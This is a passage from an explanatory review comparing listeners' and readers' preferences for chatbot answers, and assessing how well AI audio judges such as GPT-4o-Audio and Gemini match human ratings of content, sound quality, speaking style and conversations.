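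The paper counts this as a reversed winner, though readers were close to indifferent. Readers and listeners differed by 43.5 points here and by 45.5 on the wrestling plot, where readers penalized a story that crowned its champion three months too early and listeners preferred it. Chance could more easily produce either of these differences than the one on the fish question.

Broukhim and colleagues hypothesise that readers favour qualities they can check on the page, while listeners favour qualities they experience. The raters' comments loosely fit this. Listeners wrote "user" and "help" more often, and readers wrote "detail" and "response" more often. However, comments were optional and accompanied only about a third of judgments, and word counts are weak evidence of why raters preferred an answer.

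The researchers also couldn't predict which prompts would divide the groups. They sorted the prompts into 11 types, such as factual questions and requests for advice. The difference in length between the two answers explained about 5% of the variation in how far the groups diverged, and adding the type of prompt didn't explain significantly more. When developers reuse text labels for speech, some of the labels are wrong for listeners, and there is no known way to identify those without asking people to listen.

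### Other voices and spoken conversations

All the results so far depend on one synthetic voice. To see whether another voice would change them, Broukhim and colleagues repeated the listening condition on 30 of the prompts with three new voices and 48 new raters. They kept the words the same and transcribed every clip to make sure. This is the average gap between scores when raters declared a winner:

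| | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.4 | 37.3 to 45.6 |
| Original voice (Kokoro, female) | 29.3 | 25.7 to 32.9 |
| Kokoro, male | 28.1 | 24.7 to 31.5 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female, higher pitch | 26.1 | 23.1 to 29.1 |
| Chatterbox, most expressive | 36.7 | 33.0 to 40.5 |

The male voice and the higher female voice gave much the same gap as the original, so the difference between listeners and readers isn't specific to one voice. Chatterbox's pitch varied almost twice as much as the original voice's, and its gap fell between the original's and the readers'. After the researchers allowed for differences between raters and between prompts, Chatterbox's gap wasn't significantly different from either. Its expressiveness may have brought listeners closer to readers, but the cause could instead be its speed or chance. It was the fastest voice, at 200 words a minute against 158, and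 only 16 people heard it.

In the main study, listeners read the earlier conversation on a screen and then heard the answers, a combination few voice assistant users would encounter. In a second follow-up, new listeners heard the earlier turns as well, using another set of 30 prompts, all taken from longer conversations. One group of 23 heard a male voice for the user and the original female voice for the chatbot.

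The two-voice group had an average gap of 29.1 points, compared with 31.9 for readers and 19.0 for the original listeners on the same prompts. The difference between the two groups of listeners just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). On raw scores, the two-voice group was close enough to the readers to pass a formal test of equivalence, but it didn't pass when the researchers adjusted for each rater's spread. So the condition most like a real spoken conversation gave results that looked more like reading. If this holds up in a larger sample, the listeners' smaller gap in the main study may come partly from mixing written history with spoken answers, and it would be too simple to say that listeners have smaller gaps.

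The other group, described in the last section, heard a single voice for both sides of the conversation, with a marker on screen showing who was speaking. They had the smallest gap, at 16.5 points, but this number is hard to trust because ten of the 22 listeners hardly moved the slider. Someone who rates everything about 80 will have small gaps regardless of what they think of the answers.

Broukhim and colleagues divided this group by how long each person took. The faster half's scores didn't distinguish between answers at all. The slower half had a gap of 19.6, close to the original listeners' 19.0, so careless raters don't seem to fully explain the narrow gap. The researchers devised this check after seeing the problem, and they can't say whether the single voice made people lose interest or they drew an unlucky sample. Only two of the 23 people in the two-voice group gave such flat scores.

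This group's winners also show that 30 prompts are too few for a firm conclusion. They matched the readers' winners on 60% of prompts and the original listeners' on 50%. If the medium decided the winner, we would expect them to match the original listeners' more often.

### What other studies found

An earlier experiment in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* gives a clearer picture of what bothers listeners, because it asked about specific qualities instead of an overall score. GPT-4 answered 80 prompts that a person might plausibly put to a voice assistant, and Amazon's Polly software read the answers aloud. Three annotators judged each answer in each medium. Each annotator did the task both ways, in random order, and had no text to look at when listening. They scored six qualities from 0 to 2:

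| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. The scoring treated too little and too much as equally bad, but excess accounted for 90% of the lower scores for length and 87.5% of those for information. People thought the answers were just as correct and helpful when they heard them as when they read them, but found the spoken answers too long.

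This can be true even though Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners still gave longer answers higher scores. An answer can contain more of what the user wanted and also be too long, and an overall score combines the two. The starting length probably matters too. In a later test in *Speechworthy*, GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 182 words, which is more than a minute of speech. With instructions based on advice for radio presenters, the average fell to about 40 words or fewer, and listeners preferred the adapted answers or called a tie in 88.3% of comparisons.

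Shorter answers weren't always better, though. When asked which country had once ruled Goa, one adapted model replied only "Portugal", and listeners preferred a longer answer that included some information about Goa. The most successful version of Falcon, a small model, gave slightly longer answers than the original (51 words against 45).

*Speechworthy* doesn't show how often people prefer a different answer when they listen instead of read. It compared reading and listening using scores for single answers, and all of its 20,000 preference pairs came from people who listened. Readers might have preferred the shorter answers too.

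Listening also changes what people take away from a recording. For *Speech vs. Transcript*, Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024) asked professionals to summarise 1,002 two-minute excerpts from radio interviews. Two people summarised each excerpt after listening to it, and two others worked from a transcript. The listeners' summaries averaged 57 words, compared with 79 for the readers', and overlapped less with the names, places and other specifics in the interview. Sharma and colleagues think that listeners kept to the main points because details are much easier to look up in a transcript than to find again in a recording.

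That explanation would fit the wrestling plot, where readers could check the timeline while listeners had to remember it. But writing a summary is a different task from choosing between two answers, so the support is indirect.

The study also concludes that listeners' summaries were more factually consistent with the source, but its evidence is mixed. An automatic scoring model scored them slightly higher than readers' summaries, at 84.6 against 82.7 out of 100. But when 15 people compared summaries of 30 excerpts, they judged the readers' version more factually consistent in 40% of comparisons and the listeners' version in 23%, and called the rest equal. They also thought the readers' summaries represented the interview better, by 49% to 21%. These judges had the transcript, so the medium may have affected them as well as the writers, by leading them to reward details that are easy to find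 in a transcript.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote summaries of about the same length whether they listened or read (77 and 75 words). Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of them used a chatbot, so they put little trust in this part of the data.

### Which kinds of speech the results cover

Chatbots wrote all of the answers in Broukhim and colleagues' study for people to read. The results therefore apply to the common practice of reading text data aloud, but may not apply to answers written to be heard. Those answers would presumably contain fewer of the stray passages and long elaborations that listeners and readers disagreed about. But the synthetic voice also had little of the emotion or hesitation of natural speech. Readers would not hear these, so natural speech could just as well produce more disagreement.

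The raters all lived in the United States, and 88% were native English speakers. People listening in a second language may find long spoken answers harder to follow, but the study can't show whether their preferences would differ from readers' more than native speakers' do. The researchers also removed anything offensive or distressing beforehand, so nobody judged a harmful answer or a refusal. A refusal might seem colder aloud than on a screen, and bad medical advice might be more convincing. Because the study tested neither possibility, it gives developers no evidence for or against reusing text labels in safety training.

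## How close do AI ratings come to human ratings of the same answers?

Broukhim and colleagues also gave their 100 prompts to AI raters from three model families, collecting ten ratings per prompt in each medium on the same 1–100 scale that people used. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the written answers and its GPT-4o-Audio rated the recordings, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash each rated both. All the audio raters received the sound directly rather than a speech recognizer's transcript.

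AI ratings are much easier to collect than human ones. The researchers released AI scores for all 3,113 conversations in the pool from which they drew the 100 prompts, but collecting nine human ratings per clip for the whole pool was not feasible.

### Ten ratings from one model

Ten ratings from one model contain much less information than ratings from ten people. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request might produce a score of 78 one time and 82 the next. Averaging ten scores removes most of that randomness, but it doesn't remove biases the model shows every time, such as scoring generously or overrating answers with lots of detail.

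People have habits like these too, but they differ from person to person, so a panel's average cancels many of them out. (It doesn't cancel habits that the whole panel shares. The panels in this study were all American, for example.)

The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how much this matters. If the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings are worth

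n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.8 for repeated ratings from one model, which is an invented figure. Ten ratings are then worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent ratings. A hundred would still be worth less than 1.25. Close agreement among the ten scores would show that the model repeats itself, which says little about whether a listener would agree with it.

### How closely the scores match

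For each answer, the researchers compared the average of the AI scores with the average from about nine people:

| | Correlation, audio | Average error, audio | Correlation, text | Average error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio / GPT-4o | 0.698 | 12.27 | 0.693 | 14.29 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.707 | 13.59 | 0.475 | 20.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 0.723 | 12.34 | 0.625 | 18.47 |

The error is the mean absolute error in points. All three model families' ratings were closer to human ratings in audio than in text, though the OpenAI models' audio and text correlations were practically equal.

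The three audio correlations are too similar to rank the models. With 200 clips, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.76, and the real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the clips come in pairs. Gemini's drop to 0.475 in text is unlikely to be due to chance.

Noise in the listeners' average scores limits any rater's expected correlation with them to about 0.90 (the square root of the panel's ICC of 0.806). GPT-4o-Audio's correlation was 0.698, and dividing that by 0.90 gives 0.78 as an estimate of its correlation with the average of a very large panel. The same estimate is 0.76 for the combined scores of three listeners and 0.80 for four, so on this measure GPT-4o-Audio does about as well as three or four listeners combined. Among the text raters, GPT-4o does about as well as six readers combined, Qwen as well as three or four, and Gemini as well as between one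 and two.

These equivalents are rough and apply only to scoring clips across the whole collection. They don't show that a model can replace three listeners choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

AI scores are closer to people's scores for audio than for text, but the AI error for audio is larger relative to the gap people leave between a better answer and a worse one. The median gap between winner and loser is 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. GPT-4o-Audio's error is 61% of the listeners' gap, while GPT-4o's is 42% of the readers' gap. The pattern is the same for Gemini (68% for audio, 59% for text) and Qwen (62% for audio, 54% for text).

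The researchers also compared AI and human ratings for their additional voices. The match was weakest for Serena, the higher-pitched female voice from Qwen3-TTS. This could mean that AI raters are less reliable for some voices, but each voice had only 30 prompts, or 60 clips. With 60 clips, the interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.54 to 0.81, which is too wide to establish a difference between voices.

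### GPT-4o scores generously

A model can make large errors because it misjudges answers, or because it judges them sensibly but scores them all too high. We can partly separate these causes using the study's comparison with the original PRISM users, who rated the answers in their own conversations.

The last section mentioned two conflicting versions of this comparison. One set of figures is in the version of the paper from February 2026 and the other in the main results of the current version. This is how far each group's average was above or below the original users':

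| | February version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | −8.03 | +0.41 |
| Listeners | −1.15 | +7.29 |
| GPT-4o, reading | +1.84 | +10.29 |
| GPT-4o-Audio, listening | +9.18 | +17.62 |

Every row moved up by the same 8.4 points. Changes to the new human or AI ratings are very unlikely to have moved all four groups equally, so the PRISM average almost certainly fell by 8.4 points between versions. PRISM is public, so anyone can recalculate the average for these 200 answers and see which version is right.

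Listeners seemed to be better stand-ins for real users in the February figures. Readers seem to be better in the current figures, which makes sense at first glance because the original users also read the answers.

Comparing the AI with the new human raters doesn't require the PRISM average, because it cancels out. GPT-4o scored answers 9.88 points higher than readers did (10.29 − 0.41), and GPT-4o-Audio scored them 10.33 points higher than listeners did (17.62 − 7.29). The February figures give the same differences to within a hundredth of a point.

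Most of GPT-4o-Audio's error comes from scores that were too high. Its average error was 12.27 points, and its scores were 10.33 points too high on average. If both figures cover the same clips, scores that were too high contributed 11.30 points to the average error, and scores that were too low contributed 0.97. The same calculation for GPT-4o in text gives 12.09 and 2.20 points.

A model's average offset from the human scores can't be larger than its average error, so the errors in the first table limit how large the offset could be for Gemini and Qwen. In audio, Gemini's scores were at most 13.6 points above or below the listeners' on average, and Qwen's at most 12.3. In text, the limits are 20.1 points for Gemini and 18.5 for Qwen. The average errors alone aren't enough to tell how much of the error is a steady offset and how much is scatter.

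A developer could easily correct a steady offset by paying people to rate a few dozen clips, measuring the difference between their scores and the AI's, and subtracting it from all of the AI's scores. Without this correction, any fixed cut-off is misleading. GPT-4o-Audio's average score was roughly 85, so a rule that keeps answers scoring 80 or more would keep many that listeners considered mediocre.

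Generous scores also leave less room at the top of the scale. If a model scores two answers 92 and 94, it may have detected little difference between them, or a larger difference that the scale had too little room to show.

### Why might AI and people agree more in audio?

Broukhim and colleagues suggest that audio models may pick up something in the recordings that a text model can't. Several other explanations are also possible, and the data can rule out only some of them.

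Part of the difference between the models' errors in audio and text comes from noise in the human averages. Based on the variances for the 30 prompts in the earlier table, even a perfect rater would have an average error of about 6.0 points against the listeners' averages and 6.8 against the readers'. This 0.8-point difference could explain some of the 2.0-point difference for GPT-4o, but little of the 6-point differences for Gemini and Qwen.

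Listeners also scored answers 6.9 points higher than readers did. GPT-4o-Audio scored them 7.3 points higher than GPT-4o did, so the OpenAI models' ratings were about ten points too high in both media. Gemini and Qwen may have had a smaller offset from human scores in audio, which could explain part of their lower error there. It wouldn't explain their higher correlations, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

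OpenAI's audio and text raters are different models, so the audio model might be the better rater. But Gemini and Qwen each used one model for both audio and text, and they had the larger differences.

The two remaining explanations are harder to separate. The audio models may detect something relevant in the sound, as the researchers suggest. But the recordings used one neutral voice and had few audible faults, so there was little to detect. The models could have responded to how long an answer took or how awkward a list sounded when read aloud, but not to differences in warmth or emotion, because there were none.

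Alternatively, the models' ratings may be closer to listeners' ratings of speech than to readers' ratings of text. For example, readers barely penalised the answer with the invented dialogue, but listeners marked it down. If a text model and an audio model both penalised such faults heavily, the audio model would agree with listeners but the text model would disagree with readers. This is speculation, but a model could match listeners better in this way without hearing the answers as they do.

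It would help to compare each AI rater's scores with both listeners' and readers' scores, which the released data should allow. If audio models pick up what matters to listeners, their scores should follow listeners' preferences more closely than readers', particularly on prompts where the two groups disagreed. Average scores aren't enough to test this. GPT-4o never heard a recording, yet its average for the written answers was only 3.0 points above the listeners' average, much closer than GPT-4o-Audio's.

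### Does the AI pick the same winner?

Comparing an average error of 12 to 14 points with the median gap of 20 makes GPT-4o-Audio look worse than it is, because its errors are mostly in the same direction. Such errors cancel when the scores are compared, so they do much less harm than errors in opposite directions. An AI rater that scored the better answer 12 points too low and the worse one 12 points too high, for example, would reverse a 20-point lead.

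If GPT-4o-Audio's errors follow a bell curve, an average offset of 10.33 and an average error of 12.27 imply a standard deviation of about 11 points around the offset. If the errors on the two answers to a prompt are also unrelated, the error in the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of about 15 points (11 × √2). Under these assumptions, the AI would pick the answer that listeners rated higher about 90% of the time when the listeners' averages are 20 points apart, and 63% of the time when they are 5 points apart.

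Those percentages could be wrong in either direction. The model will do better than they suggest if it overrates both answers to certain prompts, because more of its error cancels, and worse if it tends to score good and bad answers too similarly. The 20-point gap was also the median for individual listeners who had declared a winner. The gap between panel averages will often be smaller, because scores partly cancel when listeners disagree about which answer won.

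The correlations also don't show how well the models pick the better of two answers, because differences between prompts can inflate them. If half of the variation in listeners' average scores comes from these differences, a rater that gave both answers to each prompt the listeners' average for the pair would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with the listeners, even though it could never pick the better answer. The correlations for the three audio models are about the same.

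Broukhim and colleagues don't report how often the AI raters and the listeners preferred the same answer. This agreement rate is the most important number for anyone buying AI labels to train a speech model.

The existing scores are enough to calculate how often an AI rater picks the same winner as the listeners, but 100 prompts would give an imprecise answer. Two full panels of listeners would probably agree on only about 60% of winners in this material, so an AI rater could be as good as a second panel and still not get far above 50%. If it matched the listeners on 60 of 100 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which hardly rules out guessing. It would take about 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from guessing. The released collection has plenty of other conversations with AI scores, but people would have to listen to them and rate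 them first.

Another study gives a reason to be careful about inferring winners from scores. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, asked GPT-4o-Audio to judge sound quality in two ways. In one test the model heard both recordings and picked the better one. In the other it scored each recording separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher score as the winner, giving half credit for equal scores. These are the percentages of correct winners, where guessing would get 50%:

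| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic English speech | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| Mandarin speech with added noise | 46.5 | 70.5 |
| Synthetic Thai speech | 51.5 | 65.5 |

Separate scoring was little better than guessing. Giving the model four examples, joined into one audio file, helped somewhat, but the results were still only 55.3%, 59.3% and 53.5%. Without examples, the scores themselves were also far off, with a mean squared error above 3 in all three data sets, or a typical miss of about 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

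A 1–5 scale produces many ties, while the average of ten ratings on a 1–100 scale produces very few. Manakul and colleagues also tested judgments of sound, whereas the AI raters in the fish-question study mostly judged content. So Manakul and colleagues' result doesn't rule out using the newer scores to pick winners, but it is a reason to ask the model to compare the two clips instead, or at least to check the scores against human choices.

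### Does a model give the same verdict on speech and text?

The people in the last section sometimes changed their preference when the same words were presented in a different medium. Manakul and colleagues looked for a similar effect in AI raters, using 7,800 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare written answers from two chatbots. They kept only short conversations that would make sense aloud and used Kokoro to turn them into speech, picking one of 12 voices at random for each comparison. The AI raters had to choose one answer or call a tie, and were told to judge only the content, not the voice.

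The researchers tried each model with the original text and with the recordings. For the stronger models, they also tried a transcript made by a small speech recognizer. The table shows how often each choice matched the original human label:

| | Text | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% | 55.0% | 51.8% |
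| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Typhoon2-Audio | 44.4% | 42.9% | |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9% | 32.9% | |

With three options, random guessing would match about 33% of the labels. About a fifth of the human labels are ties, so a model that always named a winner could match at most about 80%.

The OpenAI and Google models scored less than two percentage points lower on audio than on text. The two open models dropped by about as much, though Manakul and colleagues describe those drops as significant, and Qwen2-Audio was close to chance on both. The Gemini and OpenAI models also did at least as well with the recording as with a transcript, and the recording's advantage was statistically significant for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. This makes sense when the rater is judging content, because a small speech recognizer makes transcription mistakes that the audio model can avoid.

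When the open models also had to answer in speech, Qwen2-Audio matched only 6% of labels and Typhoon2-Audio only 10%. Random choices would do far better, so most of their replies probably didn't contain a usable verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 56.3% in the same test.

The stronger models were about equally accurate in text and audio, which Manakul and colleagues call "remarkable consistency". GPT-4o-Audio, for example, was right on 57.3% of items in text and 55.6% in audio. Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the model gave the same verdicts, because the items it got right in both media could make up anywhere from 13% to 56% of the total. The true overlap is probably large, but confirming that would take an item-by-item comparison. The comparison should also repeat each question in the same medium, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question.

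Agreement with the human ranking of whole chatbots is even less informative here. Qwen2-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ranking for the recordings, although its individual choices were no better than guesses. GPT-4o-Audio's rankings had a correlation of about 0.97 in both media.

The human labels in this test came from people who read the answers. The test therefore shows that a strong audio model can listen to a recorded answer and reach the same judgment as someone who read it, which is useful for checking whether a voice assistant's answers are correct and complete. It doesn't show that the model can predict what a listener would prefer. When listeners and readers disagree, as they did about the fish, a model that always gives the same verdict on the text and the recording will be wrong about at least one group.

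The small drop in accuracy from text to audio is also ambiguous. The model may have misrecognized some words, or it may have judged a few of the answers more as a listener would. Both would count as errors because the labels came from people who read the answers.

### From "full replacements" to a "proxy"

In the abstract they posted on 26 February 2026, Broukhim and colleagues wrote that their results supported using AI ratings as "full replacements for human annotations". The current abstract more cautiously describes AI ratings as a "proxy for human annotations" and an early signal for choosing which material to use. But in the current introduction, they still write that AI ratings can replace or sort ambiguous pairs "without sacrificing label quality".

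The February version presented its results as extending to audio earlier research in which a GPT model agreed with human judges on about 80% of text comparisons. But the earlier research measured how often the model and the judges made the same choice, while the new study measured how far apart the AI and human scores were.

The revised wording fits the numbers better. With its ten-point offset removed, GPT-4o-Audio's score is a reasonable proxy for the average score listeners would give an answer read in this neutral voice. It could help a developer find answers that most people will dislike, or [choose which pairs should get more human raters], but it doesn't justify replacing listeners when the labels record which of two answers is better.

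## On which speech judgements do AI raters match listeners, and on which do they fail?

The AI raters in the last section mostly judged words, because nearly every answer came in a plain synthetic voice. Developers also want labels for how clean, natural or expressive a voice sounds, and AI raters' results on these judgements vary sharply by task. In one set of tests, GPT-4o-Audio picked the more natural of two synthetic English recordings as often as people did, but did barely better than chance at picking the faster of two recordings.

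Most models in these tests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so current models may not share all their failures. The newest judge with a published comparison against human ratings is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which still often disagreed with people in an October 2026 benchmark.

### The words

Manakul and colleagues used their spoken Chatbot Arena answers to rank the chatbots as well as to compare single answers. On a sample of 1,000 comparisons, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.90 for GPT-4o-Audio (the December 2024 version) and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025). Giving each model four solved examples and joining the recordings into one file raised the correlations to 0.93 for GPT-4o-Audio and 0.88 for Gemini.

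With all 7,800 comparisons, both models' correlations rose to 0.97, so a higher correlation can come from more data instead of better judgment. The human labels came from readers, though, and listeners might rank a long-winded chatbot lower.

Poor sound quality doesn't seem to hinder AI raters much when they judge only the words. When Manakul and colleagues added white noise almost as loud as the speech, GPT-4o-Audio kept between 73% and 93% of its verdicts, depending on the type of verdict.

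Broukhim and colleagues' study is still the best evidence on how AI raters compare with people who listened to the speech when judging its words. The correlations between AI and human scores were about 0.7.

### Sound quality

For sound quality, Manakul and colleagues took 200 pairs from each of three collections that people had already rated from 1 to 5. The collections cover the naturalness of synthetic English speech, the quality of Mandarin speech with added noise, and the pronunciation of synthetic Thai speech. The table shows how often each rater picked the recording with the higher human rating. GPT-4o-Audio had four solved examples and joined recordings, and the table also includes two specialised predictors of human ratings, UTMOS and MOSANET+:

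| | English | Mandarin | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 71.0% | 74.5% | 64.0% |
| UTMOS | 77.5% | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| MOSANET+ | 85.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Two new human annotators | 71.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o-Audio matched the annotators in English and came within 3.5 points of them in Mandarin, a gap well within the error of a 200-pair sample. In Thai it was 13.5 points behind, too large a gap to attribute to chance. MOSANET+ beat GPT-4o-Audio in English and Mandarin but not in Thai, so a specialised model may lose its advantage in a new language. The English result also comes from easy pairs, since the two ratings in each pair differed by more than a point.

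Zhang and colleagues provide a harder test of naturalness, using six recent text-to-speech systems that speak Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. Two trained annotators compared each pair of recordings, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Each pair received 2.49 judgments on average, so the first two annotators disagreed about half the time. Expressive speech was harder to judge. All the annotators agreed on 44.3% of pairs when the systems imitated emotional, accented or whispered speech or video game characters, compared with 54.5% for ordinary speech.

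The 1,000 test pairs come only from pairs on which all annotators agreed and none called a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the more natural recording in 69.1% of these pairs, GPT-4o-Audio in 67.4%, the open model Kimi-Audio in 67.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 66.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of these four models may be due to chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini Audio scored 50.5%, about what guessing would give. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on expressive speech (66.2%) than on ordinary speech (73.5%), even though the annotators had agreed on every pair in both groups.

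Zhang and colleagues also tried two detectors of fake speech, on the theory that the recording rated less likely to be fake should sound more natural. Listeners found that recording more natural in only 46.7% of pairs for one detector and 38.3% for the other. The acoustic traces that the second detector relies on therefore tend to favour the recording that listeners find less natural.

A new listener would certainly disagree with some of the labels, even though the annotators all agreed on them, so Gemini's 69.1% should not be compared with a human ceiling of 100%. Suppose that in each pair, three in four people prefer the same recording, and we keep only the pairs on which two people agree. A third person would match the label on 70% of those pairs. The real figure is probably higher, since two people agree more often when the difference is obvious.

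The human labels can be predicted with more than 69% accuracy, since a trained model did better than that. Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that scored 60.6%, and trained it to imitate Gemini's written reasoning about pairs of recordings. They then used reinforcement learning on pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, rewarding the model when it matched the human label. The trained model scored 77.2%, or 79.4% when ten of its outputs were combined for each pair. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data scored 72.7%.

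These gains may be smaller with other annotators or speech systems, because the training and test labels came from the same pool of annotators listening to the same six systems. All the annotators worked for a firm in China, and those who judged English needed only a level equivalent to CET-6, a Chinese university English exam. Most were presumably not native speakers, so the trained model may judge how natural English sounds differently from a native listener.

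*GSRM* (2026), a project to train a reward model for speech naturalness, also found that leading speech models judged naturalness poorly without further training. Its researchers gave text models a written description of acoustic features that software had extracted from each recording. They concluded that speech models can reason well enough about naturalness but don't reliably pick up the fine details of a voice from raw audio.

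### The manner of speaking

GPT-4o-Audio's results on simple questions about a voice support that conclusion. Manakul and colleagues asked it whether two recordings of a word had the same pronunciation, which of two recordings by one speaker was faster, and whether two recordings came from the same person. With a basic prompt, it was right 46.0% of the time on pronunciation, 46.9% on speed and 61.5% on speaker identity, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

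Joining the two recordings into one file alone raised the pronunciation score to 66.0%. Adding four examples raised it to 66.5%, close to the human annotators' 69.5%. The researchers suggest that a model compares sounds better when no text comes between them. In this test, GPT-4o-Audio had spoken one of the two words in each pair, so it was partly judging its own pronunciation.

Accuracy on speaking rate improved much less, to 55.3% with the same method, while people scored 77.8%. On 187 pairs, 55.3% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Another arrangement of the examples scored 63.7%, but it was one of 16 prompting methods tried on the same pairs, and it did worse than the chosen method on four of the other five tasks.

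A developer doesn't need an AI rater to compare speaking rates. Manakul and colleagues made the correct labels by dividing the number of speech sounds in each recording by its length, which ordinary software can do. The result matters more as a warning about broader judgments, because a model that can't tell which recording is faster may not be able to tell whether a speaker slowed down for emphasis.

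On recognising speakers, GPT-4o-Audio reached 70.0% with joined recordings and examples, against 83.0% for people.

#### Following instructions about style

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. They gave four speech models 20 sentences to say in particular ways, such as while sobbing, with stress on certain words or with a change of pace partway through. Four people scored the 80 recordings from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instructions. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them too, with each model's five attempts at a recording combined into one result.

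The average Pearson correlation was 0.596 between two people's scores, 0.640 between Gemini's scores and a person's, and 0.355 between GPT-4o-Audio's and a person's. With only 80 recordings, the interval around Gemini's figure runs from about 0.49 to 0.75, so Gemini did roughly as well as a person but not demonstrably better.

Matching one person is a modest standard. By the square-root rule used earlier for panels, a rater who knew the average opinion exactly would have a correlation of about 0.77 with any one person. By the same reasoning, Gemini's scores are about as accurate as the average of one and a half people's, so a developer who replaced a panel of four with Gemini would lose accuracy.

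The AI raters also had trouble separating the weaker systems. People gave GPT-4o-Audio's speech an average score of 3.65 and the other three systems averages between 2.15 and 2.39. Both AI raters also ranked GPT-4o-Audio first, but they put GPT-4o-mini-Audio last, while people put it second. The human averages for the bottom three are so close that their order could easily change with different raters.

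#### Ranking systems that speak expressively

Manakul and colleagues produced the ranking of 13 voice systems mentioned earlier using SpeakBench, a set of 82 spoken instructions, such as to whisper a bedtime story or to count down from ten while speeding up. Four annotators compared the responses on both content and delivery.

With a basic prompt, the rankings from GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of 0.73 and 0.85 with the human ranking. The researchers then had each model judge words, delivery and sound quality separately and took a majority vote, which raised the correlations to 0.80 and 0.91. Adding examples and joined recordings raised GPT-4o-Audio's correlation further, to 0.85, but lowered Gemini's to 0.86. With only 13 systems, the interval around 0.91 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.97, so it's hard to say which prompt is best.

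The correlation of 0.91 also depends on how different the systems were. People preferred the best system's responses 80% of the time and the worst system's 12% of the time, so those two were easy to tell apart. The five systems that people ranked third to seventh had human win rates between 56% and 67%. Within that group, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of −0.3 with the human one. It put people's seventh choice third and their third choice sixth. Four of the five had win rates within about three points of one another, so the human order is uncertain too, but the overall correlation is weak evidence that Gemini can choose between two similar systems.

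#### Why S2S-Arena's results changed

*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark and at first reached a much less favorable conclusion about AI judges. According to Chiang and colleagues, the early work found that judgements from Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-Audio didn't align with people's.

This conflicts with AudioJudge less than it seems to. In AudioJudge, Qwen2-Audio was also close to chance, even on words alone. GPT-4o-Audio did better, but its strong results were for ranking whole systems and depended partly on careful prompting.

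The later version of S2S-Arena reports much better agreement between people and newer AI raters. Jiang and colleagues had 19 people compare pairs of responses to spoken instructions and asked AI raters to do the same. Each AI rater heard the instruction and both responses as one recording, and neither people nor AI raters could choose a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human choice 82.9% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.66), and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni did so 73.2% of the time (kappa 0.47).

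Newer models probably explain some of the improvement, and joined recordings may explain some too, given how much they helped in AudioJudge. The types of response also matter, because the systems ranged from early academic prototypes to commercial products, and a response that fails to follow the instruction at all is easy to mark down. Gemini's 83% agreement rate on such pairs doesn't mean it would do as well on two competent readings of the same sentence.

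*ParaS2S*, a system for training voice assistants to respond to a speaker's tone, judges speech in several stages because an audio model that does it in one step can "hallucinate" a speaking style. According to its abstract, the staged judge correlates well with human preferences.

### Whole conversations

People agree less about conversations, which makes it easier for an AI rater to match them. Chiang and colleagues had each of their four speech models play both roles in a dialogue, then asked the same kinds of raters to score a minute of it for style. The average correlation between two people was 0.253, compared with 0.319 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person and 0.305 between GPT-4o-Audio and a person.

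Chiang and colleagues conclude that AI raters are at least as good as human evaluators for this task. That is fair if the comparison is with one person. By the calculation above, Gemini predicts what listeners in general would think about as well as the average of two people's ratings does. But people agree so little on this task that an average of two is still a poor guide.

The raters also had to say whether each dialogue was likely to be a real one between two people. This is how often they said yes:

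| Source of dialogue | People | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 51% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini-Audio | 43% | 96% | 64% |
| Step-Audio | 25% | 73% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29% | 63% | 5% |

GPT-4o-Audio judged most of the machine dialogues to be human, including nearly all of those from the smaller version of the model. Gemini distinguished human from machine recordings more clearly, but it rated the two weakest systems much lower than people did and the other two higher. Both models correctly ranked the human recordings first, but either would give a misleading estimate of how often a voice system fools people.

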